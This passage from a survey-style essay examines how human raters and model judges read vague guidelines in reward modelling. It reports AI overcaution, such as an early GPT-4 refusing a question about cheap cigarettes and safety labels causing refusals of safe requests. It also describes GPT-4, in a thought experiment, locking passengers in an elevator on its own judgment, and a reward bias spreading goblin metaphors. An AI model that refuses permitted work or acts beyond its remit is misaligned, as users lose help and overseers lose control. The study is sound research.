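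A likely reason is that the network is trained on each pair only a few times and must predict the choice from the text. If longer responses usually win, it may learn to give them high scores even when raters are split over length. The training data contained information about disagreement, but the models didn't learn to predict which new pairs would be contested. A model judge did little better. It picked a winner in 73.8% of the contested pairs in MultiPref and in 73.1% of the pairs on which raters agreed.

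### When raters would accept more than one answer

A forced choice can also hide the fact that a rater would accept several answers, as Guerdan and colleagues argue. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead let people accept or reject each response separately. They based their prompts on Malaysian online discussions of subjects such as religion, language and work, and collected three responses to each prompt from different language models. Three of their 20 Malaysian participants judged each response and gave a short reason for each judgment. After filtering, the data covered 107 prompts.

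On 85 of those prompts, or 79%, at least two of the three responses each had majority acceptance. Chua and colleagues call the runners-up a "hidden consensus", because a method that picks one winner per prompt would discard them. One prompt asked about using Malay in a private company. All three participants accepted a response with practical workplace advice, and two also accepted one that discussed the tension between national identity and business communication.

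Participants accepted 625 of the 963 responses they judged, or 65%. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more majority-supported responses, which is close to the 79% observed. The 79% figure therefore shows that participants were fairly easy to satisfy, but it is not evidence that they judged the responses from different cultural perspectives. Their written reasons are better evidence of that, though the published examples are only illustrations.

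Chua and colleagues also didn't train a reward model. A reward model gives the runner-up a score, which may be close to the winner's, instead of discarding it. The study's more useful result is that participants accepted more than one response in 70% of their judgements, which forced choices would have hidden.

### Scores with a spread

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which replaces the single score for each response with a range of possible scores. In one version, the model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, which describe a bell curve. The predicted chance that a rater prefers A to B is then

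P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. If A's mean is one point higher and both standard deviations are 0.5, the model predicts that 92% of raters will prefer A. If both are 2, it predicts 64%. In the other version, the model assigns a probability to each of ten evenly spaced scores, so the distribution can have any shape that ten points allow.

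The researchers first tried the method on artificial data in which some options had the same value to everyone, while others were equally likely to be worth a great deal or nothing. These divisive options had the highest average value, but standard training produced scores that closely followed Borda count and put them near the middle. The distributional model correctly gave them a wide spread of scores.

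They then used Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data, in which raters judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. A reward model trained on the combined data doesn't receive the standard used for each pair. This caused little trouble at first, because most of the harmlessness prompts were designed to provoke bad behaviour and a model could infer the standard from the prompt. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the other standard.

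r² is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between responses rather than from the spread around each response's mean. For the bell-curve version, r² was 0.89 with only helpfulness data, 0.77 with only harmlessness data, and 0.53 with both. For the ten-score version, the values were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. The lower r² on the combined data could thus reveal that the data mixed two standards, without labels showing which standard applied to which pair.

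The next test used 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers. One response in each pair was safe and the other harmful. The researchers counted how often each reward model preferred the harmful one, and how often it matched the human choice on ordinary questions about helpfulness:

| Reward model | Preferred the harmful response | Matched human choices on helpfulness |
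|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Bell curve, mean score | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Bell curve, cautious score | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten scores, mean score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten scores, cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

A response's cautious score is the value that, according to the model, its score has only a 1% chance of falling below. A helpful but harmful response gets a high mean and a wide spread, so its cautious score is low. When a prompt asked for a Wikipedia article about tools for cutting down a stop sign, the standard model preferred the article to a refusal. The distributional model also gave the article a higher mean, but it gave the refusal a higher cautious score.

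The distributional models did worse than the standard one when the researchers used their means, so the improvement came from caution and not from learning a distribution alone. With the bell curve, caution led to about nine fewer mistakes than the standard model made on the 187 pairs, which is weak evidence, but with ten scores it led to about 22 fewer. The researchers created the conflict between standards by relabelling the data, and they didn't train a policy with any of these scores.

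Caution also favors some raters' readings over others, because it gives anyone who strongly objects to a response something close to a veto. That makes sense if the objection is that the response helps a criminal, but less sense if some raters just dislike long answers. Length was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets that Zhang and colleagues examined.

On those datasets, where the disagreements were real, the original bell-curve method matched raters' preferences only 53% of the time on MultiPref and 57% on HelpSteer2, compared with 66% and 68% for standard models. Its AUROC for finding contested pairs was 0.55 and 0.57. Zhang and colleagues improved the method by also using ties and the difference between slight and strong preferences, and by accounting for raters' tendency to judge similar responses alike. This restored accuracy to the standard level and raised the AUROC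 to 0.62 and 0.58. A model that predicted the distribution of raters' 1-to-5 scores reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2. These models are better than guessing, but they would still miss many contested pairs.

One difficulty is that choices between pairs contain little information about spread. Fang and colleagues note that multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same number leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. Raters compare only answers to the same prompt, so the scale could in principle differ from one prompt to the next. If it did, we could learn nothing by comparing the spread on one prompt with the spread on another.

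Fang and colleagues fix the scale by also labeling whether each response clears a low bar and whether it clears a high one. Suppose the bars are at 0 and 1, and a response clears the low one 84% of the time and the high one 50% of the time. The only bell curve that fits has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. For reward models trained on MultiPref, adding labels from a DeepSeek model raised accuracy on RewardBench from 71.7% to 80.4%, but accuracy on a second test fell slightly, from 59.3% to 58.2%. Because the labels came from another AI model, some of the improvement on RewardBench may reflect that model's knowledge rather than a better estimate of how much people disagree.

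### Keeping several readings

A reward model that represents ratings as a bell curve allows only one peak. If 60% of raters find a joke harmless and 40% find it vicious, the curve will be centred between the two groups, at a score that may represent nobody's view. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) avoids this by giving a probability to each point on a rating scale, so the distribution for a response can have separate peaks at high and low scores.

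Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, let the distribution of scores take any shape. Their model starts with random noise and refines it step by step into a score, as image generators turn noise into pictures. Repeating this many times for one response gives a collection of scores, which can form several peaks. When they compared these scores with repeated human ratings, they found more peaks where people disagreed more. But for data that contained only choices between two responses, they had to make up target scores, with a fixed gap between the chosen response and the rejected one. This is another sign that such choices don't determine the distribution.

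Another approach is to train several reward models. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) look for a small set of weighted models that reproduces how raters split on each pair of answers. If 60% of raters prefer a to b, models with 60% of the total weight should score a higher. In the swimming example, two models would be enough, one for each reading, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. Developers don't need to know which rater made which choice. They can train a policy on each reward model, then show users several answers, let them choose a policy, or pick one at random according to the weights. The researchers prove that a fairly small set can come close to matching any population's choices, and in their experiments these sets matched the split among raters better than the best possible single reward model.

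However, the models in the set may not correspond to the readings that raters actually had. Suppose half of the raters rank reply a over b over c, and the other half rank them in the opposite order. Every pairwise comparison comes out 50/50. The same happens if half rank b over a over c and the other half rank c over a over b. The pairwise results are therefore the same whether raters are divided over a or all rank it second.

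A developer needs more information about individual raters to distinguish these populations. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that identifying different types of rater requires rankings of at least three responses. The survey by Halpern and colleagues reports that two comparisons from each rater are enough under some further assumptions. The InstructGPT contractors' rankings contained this kind of information, but splitting them into pairs removed it from the reward model's training signal.

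Keeping every reading makes sense if raters represent a population whose views matter in their own right, which is one of the roles that Coyne describes. If raters are supposed to apply the guideline author's standard, keeping every reading may preserve mistakes. *Judging the Judges* (2026) takes nearly the opposite approach for model judges that score responses with a rubric. When two judges strongly disagree about a response, the method replaces that response's reward with the average for its group of responses, so the policy learns nothing from that response. This protects the policy from unreliable scores. But if the judges disagree because the rubric is unclear, the policy also gets no guidance on the cases that the rubric's author needs to settle.

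### What a spread leaves open

Suppose a distributional reward model predicts a wide spread of scores for a humiliating joke. Raters may disagree about what the guideline means by "harmful" or about how much humiliation matters, or their answers may vary from day to day. Siththaranjan and colleagues treat all three as hidden context, and any of them could produce the same distribution. Several peaks would suggest that raters fall into groups, but those groups could differ in how they define "harmful" or in their moral views.

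The extra labels that Fang and colleagues use don't settle this either. A rater who says a joke fails to clear the low bar may think less of the joke than other raters do, or may set the bar higher.

These methods are therefore more useful for finding contested responses than for explaining them. A developer could use the spread to decide which responses to ask raters about again. They could also collect new choices under a guideline that specifies whether humiliation counts as harm, and train a second model on them. If the spread for humiliating jokes narrows, at least some of the disagreement was probably about what the guideline meant. If it stays the same, the raters may disagree about values, or they may not have read the new definition.

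## How language models interpret the same written principles

Unlike a human rater, who may skim or miss a new definition, a model judge receives the guideline's full text with every comparison, but it still has to apply the words. He and colleagues put GPT-4 in charge of an imaginary elevator under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. An earlier passenger had said that the city was under lockdown because of a deadly virus. A couple who seemed not to know this then asked for the lobby. GPT-4 shut the doors and locked the couple in for their own safety. When the researchers told it that some time had passed, it let them out, reasoning that keeping them there risked doing more harm than good.

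Asimov's wording allows either decision. One conversation with an old model can't show how common such cases are, but two groups of researchers have since compared several models on the same written principles.

### Different models, same principle

Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, studied a method in which a language model looks at choices people have already made and proposes principles that would explain them, such as preferring the response with a concrete code example. This reverses constitutional AI, which uses principles to produce choices. A model then applies each proposed principle separately to each pair of responses and votes for A, B, or "not applicable".

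Six models each applied the same 60 principles, ten from each model. When two models both considered a principle applicable, they voted for the same response 72.2% of the time. With a second set of principles, which the models had rewritten to make them clearer, they agreed 73.0% of the time. When a single model applied the original principles again, it repeated its own vote 80.5% of the time.

Two models therefore disagreed on about 28% of votes, but one model also disagreed with itself on about 20%. Clifford and colleagues conclude that a substantial portion of the disagreement between models reflects real differences in interpretation. This seems right, but inconsistency could account for more than two-thirds of the disagreement, leaving only about eight percentage points that need another explanation.

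Agreement also varied widely between pairs of models. Pairs that included GPT-5.4-nano, the weakest of the six models, agreed on about 66% of votes, and the other pairs on about 75%. GPT-4o and DeepSeek v3.1 agreed on 80%, about as often as a typical model agreed with itself. The figures for individual pairs have wide margins of error, but they suggest that replacing one capable judge with another may change fewer labels than the overall average implies.

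However, the 72% leaves out every comparison to which only one of the two models thought the principle applied. Models agreed about applicability 83% of the time, but much of that agreement could be due to chance because most principles seldom applied. In the researchers' lists, the average principle applied to between 7% and 26% of comparisons, depending on the model and dataset. If two models each considered a principle applicable 15% of the time, they would agree about 75% of the time by chance, so 83% agreement would give a kappa of only about 0.33. Both would apply the principle to about 6% of comparisons, and exactly one would apply it to another 17%.

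### Why a list of principles is not a decision rule

Judges usually have to apply several principles at once. Suppose a user asks how to clean the gutters, and the judge must prefer responses that are useful, avoid physical danger and don't humiliate the user. Response A explains how to secure the ladder but sneers at the user for not knowing. Response B is friendly and more detailed but doesn't mention securing the ladder. A is better on physical danger, and B is better on the other two principles.

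A judge that counts votes will choose B, while one that puts physical danger first will choose A. A third might decide that both responses are useful enough, leaving one vote each and no winner. The guideline doesn't specify how to combine the principles, so each judge has to supply a method, and they can weight the principles differently even if they all agree on what "danger", "humiliate" and "useful" mean.

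Clifford and colleagues measured how often two methods of applying the same principles led to the same choice. They built lists of 30 principles from three datasets of human choices, then used each list to predict further choices from the same dataset. In one method, a language model read the whole list and picked a response. In the other, a model voted on each principle separately, and the researchers counted the votes. The two methods picked the same response 73.4% of the time.

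To improve the principles, the researchers then discarded those that rarely applied or that predicted people's choices badly, and had a model rewrite the borderline ones using examples of where they succeeded and failed. Many of the new principles contained exceptions. One favoured specific details "except when the prompt requests brevity or a simplified format". An exception like this settles one kind of conflict in advance, so the judge has less to decide. Agreement between the two methods rose to 78.4%, although this figure and the earlier one each have a margin of error of about four points.

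With the original principles, the language model predicted 64.5% of people's choices and the vote count predicted 60.7%. With the improved principles, they predicted 65.5% and 64.6%. Clifford and colleagues suggest that the language model had been making up for poor principles with its own preferences, which would explain why its advantage nearly disappeared once the principles were better. If so, some of its accuracy came from those preferences rather than from the written principles. A developer could estimate how much by having the same model judge the same responses without any principles.

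A developer might instead write down how to combine the principles. The short instruction "Go with the majority of applicable principles" worked almost as well as the language model when used with the improved principles. Clifford and colleagues also trained decision trees, which ask about one principle at a time and follow a branch according to the answer, but the trees predicted people's choices less well than the vote count did. A tree can represent a strict order of priority for 29 principles with only 59 end points, but it needs at least 2¹⁴, or 16,384, to reproduce a majority vote exactly. A tree small enough for a person to read will therefore tend to rely on a few principles and ignore the rest.

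A list's success at predicting choices doesn't show that it contains the reasons behind them, because more than one set of values can fit the same data, as with the preferences about cheese. On one of the datasets, a list from DeepSeek predicted 65.7% of choices and a list from GPT-4o mini predicted 66.0%. Many of DeepSeek's principles concerned relationships and understanding the user's feelings, while GPT-4o mini's were more about inviting the user to elaborate and giving practical advice.

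### Five judges and 56 rules

He et al. adapted 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic published for its model Claude. They then asked five open models (two Qwen, two Gemma and one Llama) whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied with each rule.

They measured disagreement with entropy. If a share p of the judges says that a response complies, the entropy is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

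It is 0 when all five judges agree, about 0.72 when they split four to one, and about 0.97 when they split three to two.

The researchers first had five judges apply all 56 rules to 1,000 conversations. For 20 of the rules, the judges were not unanimous in more than half of the conversations. For two of those rules, one about recognising a right to equality and the other about desiring only humanity's benefit, they were not unanimous in more than 85%. However, unanimity among five judges is hard to reach. If each judge independently departed from an obvious answer 13% of the time, about half of the verdicts would not be unanimous. For that share to reach 85%, each judge would have to depart from the obvious answer about a third of the time.

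Two features of the experiment probably increased the disagreement. First, Anthropic wrote the original principles for comparisons, such as choosing the response that "most supports and encourages freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood", but He and colleagues turned them into requirements that a single response either meets or doesn't. Judges with different cutoffs can therefore disagree about whether a response meets a requirement, even if they would agree on which of two responses is better. Second, the conversations were a mixture of ordinary ones, and many rules must have had little to do with them. If a rule requires an answer about spreadsheet formulas to "clearly recognize" a right to universal equality, one judge may treat silence as compliance and another as failure, even if they have the same idea of equality.

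To find out how the models interpreted rules by default, the researchers told each one to interpret a rule narrowly, then broadly, and also gave it the task without advice. Where the narrow and broad instructions led to opposite verdicts, they checked which verdict the model had given without advice. On average, all five models leaned towards the broad interpretation, but the tendency varied between rules. Most models leaned towards the narrow interpretation of the rule about being ethical and avoiding "toxicity, racism, sexism, and other forms of harm".

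Interpreting a term broadly can make a judge stricter or more lenient, depending on the rule. A broader reading of "harm" means that more responses break a rule against harm, while a broader reading of "supporting life and liberty" means that more responses satisfy a rule that requires it. A developer who knows only that a judge interprets terms broadly therefore can't predict whether it will be strict or lenient.

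### Telling judges how to interpret

After finding these different defaults, He and colleagues tested whether instructions could make the judges agree more. They wrote 12 interpretive strategies modelled on legal practice. The narrow strategy resembles textualism, which keeps close to a law's wording, and the broad one resembles purposivism, which interprets a law by its purpose. The other ten came from canons of construction, the rules of thumb courts use to interpret statutes. The researchers chose the five rules that had caused the most disagreement and ran each one on 5,000 conversations, first without a strategy and then with each strategy.

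For all five rules, disagreement was at or near its highest when the judges had no strategy. Many strategies reduced disagreement about a rule against making assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for the rule about humanity's benefit. The researchers picked these five rules because the judges disagreed about them so much without a strategy. Some improvement was therefore likely under almost any strategy, and the results may not extend to the other 51 rules.

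Entropy can rise when a developer restricts the set of permitted strategies, although He and colleagues argue that it can't because there are fewer to choose from. Suppose nine of ten strategies imply that a response complies and one implies that it doesn't, which gives an entropy of about 0.47. If the developer permits only two strategies, including the one that implies noncompliance, the entropy rises to 1. Restricting judges to a single strategy would remove the disagreement if every model applied it perfectly, but in practice they don't. For example, five models told to interpret "harm" broadly can still differ in how broadly they interpret it.

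### Rewriting the rules

The alternative is to leave the judges alone and change the text. For this experiment, He and colleagues used one judge, a Qwen model, and had it apply each rule under all 12 strategies, as if it were 12 interpreters. A smaller model proposed new wordings, and the researchers kept those that produced the least disagreement. In a second version, they trained the smaller model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for wordings that reduced disagreement and that changed few characters of the original. They again chose the five most disputed rules, which were different from the five in the previous experiment:

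| Original requirement | Revised requirement | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture and cruelty | Don't promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect privacy, reputation and similar interests | Don't infringe on them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Contain nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
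| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

When one of 12 interpreters disagrees with the rest, the entropy is about 0.41. The original rule about overall threats therefore produced as much disagreement as one dissenter in every conversation would, and the revision reduced this to the equivalent of one dissenter in about one of every 12 conversations.

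The first three revisions suggest how such small edits achieved these large reductions. Each replaces a duty to act with a prohibition. Interpreters could reasonably differ over whether an answer about spreadsheets meets a rule to oppose torture, but nearly everyone will agree that it meets a rule not to promote torture. Average disagreement over ordinary conversations could therefore fall even if the interpreters still disagreed about every conversation that was about cruelty.

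Seven people compared the selected revisions with the originals, and for each rule most of them saw no substantial change in meaning. He and colleagues acknowledge that a duty to denounce torture differs from a ban on promoting it, although they swap the old and new wordings when discussing this example. The reward for small edits can't prevent changes in meaning, since adding the word "not" alters only a few characters. Because the researchers tested the revisions on 12 versions of one model, we don't know whether the new wordings would also have increased agreement among the five different judges.

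### How far the comparison with law goes

He et al. compare writing a constitution to legislation, judging responses to adjudication, and updating the model's weights to enforcement. They point out that a typical training pipeline has none of the safeguards that legal systems use to limit the damage from unclear laws. Agencies issue detailed regulations, records of debates show what legislators intended, precedents bind later judges, and higher courts correct lower ones. Courts can also strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to follow.

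Comparing model judges with courts is most useful for identifying safeguards the models lack, such as precedent. A model judge decides each case afresh, and nothing requires it to treat a humiliating joke today as it treated a similar one yesterday. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, suggest giving a judge a collection of decided cases and asking which of them a new case most resembles, much as a common-law judge would. The model would still have to interpret, since two judges can disagree about which resemblance matters, but the guideline's author could at least inspect and correct the decided cases.

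The canons of construction transfer less well. The narrow and broad strategies sometimes lead to opposite verdicts, so they limit a judge's discretion only after someone has chosen between them. Lawyers argue about that choice partly because the legislators may be dead or may never have agreed, whereas a developer can often ask the person who wrote the guideline which verdict they intended.

When many people write a set of principles together, nobody can ask them what they collectively meant by a phrase. In an experiment described by He and colleagues, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project had about 1,000 American adults submit principles for a constitution and vote on them. The proposals included both accepting people of all races, religions and sexual orientations and not training AI on the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion. The organisers filtered out only some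 of the conflicts. Legislators also leave wording vague on purpose, because a law that each side can interpret in its own way is easier to pass. A developer's policy team might do the same with "harmful", and a rewriting procedure that removed the vagueness would then undo the compromise.

### Agreement and the intended interpretation

He et al. acknowledge that even when five model judges agree on an interpretation, their rewriting method doesn't guarantee that it is the one the principle's author intended.

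Agreement would be good evidence of a correct reading if the judges made independent mistakes. If five such judges were each right 80% of the time, the majority would be right about 94% of the time. But judges can also agree because they share a misreading, like the raters who took "harmful" to mean "illegal". This is a real possibility because language models learn from similar text and often through similar methods, and the five judges in this study came from only three model families.

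In Clifford and colleagues' data, the language model and the vote count chose the same response in 73.4% of comparisons when using the original principles. Given each method's accuracy, both must have matched the human choice in about 49% of comparisons and contradicted it in about 24%, which is about a third of the cases where the two methods agreed. With the rewritten principles, both matched the human choice in about 54% of comparisons, but both still contradicted it in about 24%.

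The extra agreement thus came almost entirely from comparisons in which both methods now matched people's choices. This is encouraging, but it probably happened because the researchers kept and rewrote principles according to how well these predicted human choices. He and colleagues instead rewarded wordings for producing agreement and staying close to the original text, regardless of whether the agreed verdict was correct. A developer using their method could have the author judge a few hundred difficult cases, then reject any new wording that moved the judges away from the author's verdicts.

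We can draw only limited conclusions from the human choices in this comparison, because the people who made them had never seen the principles and some of the choices were surely careless. No author's intention lay behind these principles, so a judge that contradicts the choices isn't misreading what an author meant.

### When a model settles an open question silently

Gur-Arieh and colleagues object to the assumption, implicit so far, that disagreement between judges is a defect to repair. They use "ambiguity collapse" for cases in which a term has several legitimate interpretations and a language model silently applies one, bypassing the discussion through which people would normally settle or contest the term's meaning. Their definition covers both words with several distinct senses and words with fuzzy boundaries, and "harmful" is an example of each.

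Gur-Arieh and colleagues give several reasons to worry when a model settles an ambiguous term, even though people do this all the time. People can ask a model far more questions than they could ask any human expert, so a single tendency can affect a vast number of decisions. Users often treat a model's polished answer as final. And when a court or a medical body settles a term, it usually gives reasons under its own name and others can challenge them, whereas a model's decision rarely comes with any such procedure.

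An American insurance case depended on whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping". One of the judges, Kevin Newsom, asked ChatGPT about the word's ordinary meaning. It answered without qualification that the installation could be part of landscaping, though other prompts produced the opposite answer. A judge would normally set out the competing definitions and explain the choice between them, so that the losing side could criticise the reasoning, but ChatGPT's confident answer obscured the fact that there was a choice to make.

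A model judge also has to interpret the rubric a developer gives it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues discuss a rubric OpenAI wrote for detecting political bias, which relies on terms such as "legitimate viewpoints" and "appropriate coverage". People from different political traditions would apply these terms differently. The model has to apply them in one particular way, and its bias score doesn't show which.

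Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore interpret the results from He and colleagues differently. They argue that if judges disagree about what serves humanity's benefit in 85% of conversations, the rule covers questions on which reasonable people differ. Rewriting the rule until the judges agree would hide a moral choice without justifying it. They would be even more troubled if all the judges had agreed from the start, because then nobody would have noticed the choice.

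The warning about unanimity seems right, and it also applies to human raters. But the 85% is weak evidence of moral disagreement, since the judges may have differed only over how to handle conversations unrelated to humanity's benefit. Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue conceptually, with examples, and do not measure how often models suppress a legitimate interpretation. They accept that models often have to pick one interpretation to be useful, and a judge that must return A or B has to do so.

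A developer can still keep a record of the alternative interpretations. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a content moderation system in which a model checks each case against several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts differ, the system sends the case back to the people who write the policy. This check would miss a case where the model interprets every paraphrase in the same questionable way. Adding judge models from different developers might catch some of those cases.

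### Leaving room for judgement

He and colleagues note that developers deciding how much ambiguity to leave in a guideline face the same trade-off as lawmakers. A precise rule is easier to apply consistently, but a broad standard can adapt to situations nobody foresaw. They think broad standards are riskier for AI systems, which lack the institutions that constrain human judges.

OpenAI has nevertheless moved some way towards broad standards. On October 29, 2026, it reorganised its Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly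 address". This is a strong reason for leaving some things open, because a list of prohibited acts can't cover everything an AI agent might do during a long task, and a model that knows the list's purpose has a better chance of handling cases the list omits.

The reorganisation kept some rules alongside the values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes an updated chain of command, which determines whose instructions take priority when instructions conflict. It also reports that models must still respect firm safety boundaries. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

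OpenAI retired most of its detailed guidance on style, and style should now adapt to what people prefer. Zhang and colleagues found that raters often disagree about length and format. A fixed rule about length would make judges more consistent but would suit only some users. Without one, a judge must work out what the particular user would like, and different judges may disagree.

The five values also bring back the problem of combining principles. Mowshowitz points out that few people would object to any of them but that they often conflict, and complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers, so they don't show what to do in hard cases. In the gutter example, one response is safer, kinder and more useful than its rival, so counting votes, following an order of priority and weighing the principles all lead to the same choice. Such an example can illustrate what the values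 mean, but a judge can learn how to trade them off only from cases in which they conflict.

The new Spec includes advice on interpretation. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns against following instructions only literally, but also against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". If a user is about to send an angry email, for example, the model can suggest that they may regret it, but it shouldn't treat its prediction as the user's decision. OpenAI applies the same approach, a limited form of what lawyers call purposivism, to instructions in the Spec itself. OpenAI's earlier *our approach to the model spec* similarly says that the Spec's preamble should help resolve ambiguity about how to apply the rest.

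The experiments by He and colleagues suggest that advice on interpretation can bring different judges closer together, but that the effect varies from rule to rule. A model in conversation can also ask the user what they meant, and the Spec encourages this when the model needs clarification. A model judge usually lacks this option. When it is labelling thousands of stored responses, it has nobody to ask unless the developer lets it mark a case as unclear and someone reads those cases.

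It is too early to tell how well the new approach works. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec and is testing new methods of teaching the values.

### Do models mean anything by "harmful"?

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that a speaker's intentions are necessary to determine what words mean on a given occasion, and that language models don't have the right kinds of intentions. If Sita says that a bat is stuck in the window, her intention determines whether she is talking about an animal or a piece of sports equipment. Similarly, when someone uses a word like "tall", their intention normally determines which standard applies. They argue that when a model produces these sentences, nothing determines which meaning or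 standard applies.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defend the opposite view, that a model can refer to things by deferring to the community whose words it uses, much as a person can talk about Aristotle without having met him. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that deference can't explain every case. Sita can defer to someone else if she is only repeating a remark she overheard about a bat. But if she sees something in the window, takes it for an animal and says that a bat is stuck there, her own intention determines that "bat" means the animal, even if everyone else can see that the object is a piece of sports equipment.

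A model judge may be a special case. Hattiangadi and Schoubye set aside cases in which a model's use of "tall" depends on what the user has already written in the prompt. A judge's prompt contains a guideline whose author had intentions, so perhaps the judge's word "harmful" gets its meaning from the author's use of it, which is close to what Cappelen and Dever would say. The judge often outputs only the letter A or B, and the developer decides how that letter is used.

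The agreement figures don't depend on whether models mean anything by their words. Clifford and colleagues counted how often two models voted for the same response. A reward model trained on those votes would be the same either way. If models mean nothing, Variance doesn't apply to them, and it would be misleading to say that a judge has misunderstood "harmful". But whoever wrote the guideline still meant something by the word, and the developer can still check whether the judge's verdicts match the ones the writer would have given.

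## Effects of divergent readings on trained behaviour

When a rater or model judge reads a guideline differently from how its author meant it, some labels will be wrong. Users will notice only if those labels shift the reward model's scores and those scores change what the policy writes. Researchers have rarely traced a misreading through all these steps. More often they start from a model's odd behaviour and work backwards, or they compare models that differ in many ways.

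### What developers blame on vague instructions

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two problems that could remain after RLHF. The model sometimes gave advice on committing crimes, and it sometimes refused innocuous requests or hedged too much. OpenAI writes that such behaviour can arise when instructions to raters are "underspecified". An early version of GPT-4 refused to say where to find cheap cigarettes, answering that it couldn't help anyone obtain "illegal or harmful products".

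OpenAI doesn't connect the model's refusal to answer the question about cigarettes to any rater's choice. A rater who thinks cigarettes are harmful may have preferred the refusal, or the model may have extended a lesson about illegal drugs on its own. To correct the behaviour, OpenAI had GPT-4 classify responses under a rubric, with options such as a refusal in the desired style or an evasive refusal, and used the result as an extra reward. A later version suggested discount shops and duty-free, and included a warning about smoking. OpenAI made other changes at the same time, so we can't tell how much the clearer rubric contributed.

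*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) gives a more specific case, also from OpenAI. Some raters ranking responses to messages about self-harm preferred those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which wouldn't help a user in another country. These raters may well have shared the researchers' values and idea of "helpful" but pictured an American user. If so, a sentence about where users live might have corrected them when a longer definition of "helpful" would not.

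Mu and colleagues replaced broad instructions with narrow yes-or-no questions, such as whether a response contains a short apology or judgemental language. A language model answered the questions, and a formula turned the answers into an extra reward. The resulting policy scored 97.1 out of 100 on a combined measure of safety and usefulness, compared with 95.8 for a policy trained only to be helpful and 91.7 for one trained on human safety labels. The human labels apparently led to so many refusals of safe requests that the loss in usefulness outweighed the gain in safety. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of vague instructions, because the new method also replaced the human raters and bypassed the reward model that would have learned from their choices.

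A later episode shows how far a small bias in a reward can spread. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* explains why the company's models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. While training an optional "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT, OpenAI had unknowingly given high rewards to metaphors about creatures. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, this personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, so goblins turned up about 78 times as often in Nerdy responses as in others. The remaining third came from other modes, because a feedback loop in training had spread the habit to them. A reading of "harmful" that slightly favours one kind of answer could spread in the same way, although the goblins aren't known to have come from misread instructions.

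### A dataset without a definition of harm

Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) audited Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*. Anthropic had left "harmful" undefined for the crowdworkers, who also wrote the prompts and were told to draw harmful responses out of a model. Their prompts suggest very different ideas of harm. Many wrote racist remarks or asked about violent crimes, while one asked what the model would write if it were eating alphabet soup.

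The auditors then read about 4,200 responses that crowdworkers had preferred as the less harmful of a pair. They considered only 11.8% acceptable, meaning that the model declined for a good reason or explained what was wrong with the request. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed, for example by repeating the question or producing nonsense. The remaining 43.7% were harmful.

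The crowdworkers may have understood "harmful" correctly and still produced the last figure, because they had to prefer one response in each pair. If both responses contain slurs, the less harmful one still goes into the dataset as preferred. Bradley-Terry scores have no zero, so a reward model learns only that this response beat a worse one. To avoid this, the crowdworkers would have needed an option to reject both responses, since even with a definition of harm they would still have had to choose one.

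To find out what models learn from the data, the auditors trained three older models that had no previous safety training. They first trained each model to imitate the preferred responses and then applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. They used the full dataset, the helpfulness data alone, and a filtered version without any prompts that contained one of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young". Each cell gives the share of safe prompts that the model refused, followed by the share of unsafe ones:

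| Starting model | Helpfulness data only | Full data | Filtered data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.1% / 0.1% | 33.7% / 61.2% | 23.2% / 49.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.1% / 1.4% | 16.0% / 44.2% | 17.2% / 39.3% |
| OPT 2.7B | 0.1% / 1.0% | 26.0% / 62.5% | 21.4% / 59.3% |

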